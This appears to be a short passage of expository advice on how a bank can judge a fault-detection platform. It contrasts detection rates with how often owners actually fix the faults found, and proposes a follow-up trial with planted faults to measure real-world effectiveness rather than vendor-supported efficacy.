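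Finding a fault does not fix it, so staff should track each alert until someone acts on it. If the platform finds 80% of the faults and the owners correct three-quarters of those in time, the process removes 60% of the faults. A product that finds 90% would raise that total only to about 68%, while getting owners to correct every fault the present product finds would raise it to 80%. The bank might do better to assign someone to handle alerts than to pay for a more accurate detector.

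A trial before purchase mostly measures efficacy, because everyone is paying attention and the vendor's best engineers are on hand. The bank can come closer to measuring effectiveness by repeating the trial with new faults six months later, after the vendor's engineers have left and the alerts have become routine. One senior manager should know about the second trial, so that staff don't report a planted fault to a regulator, but the people who answer the alerts should not. If the share of faults found and repaired has fallen from, say, 60% to 35%, the bank can find out whether the detector got worse or people stopped reading its alerts.
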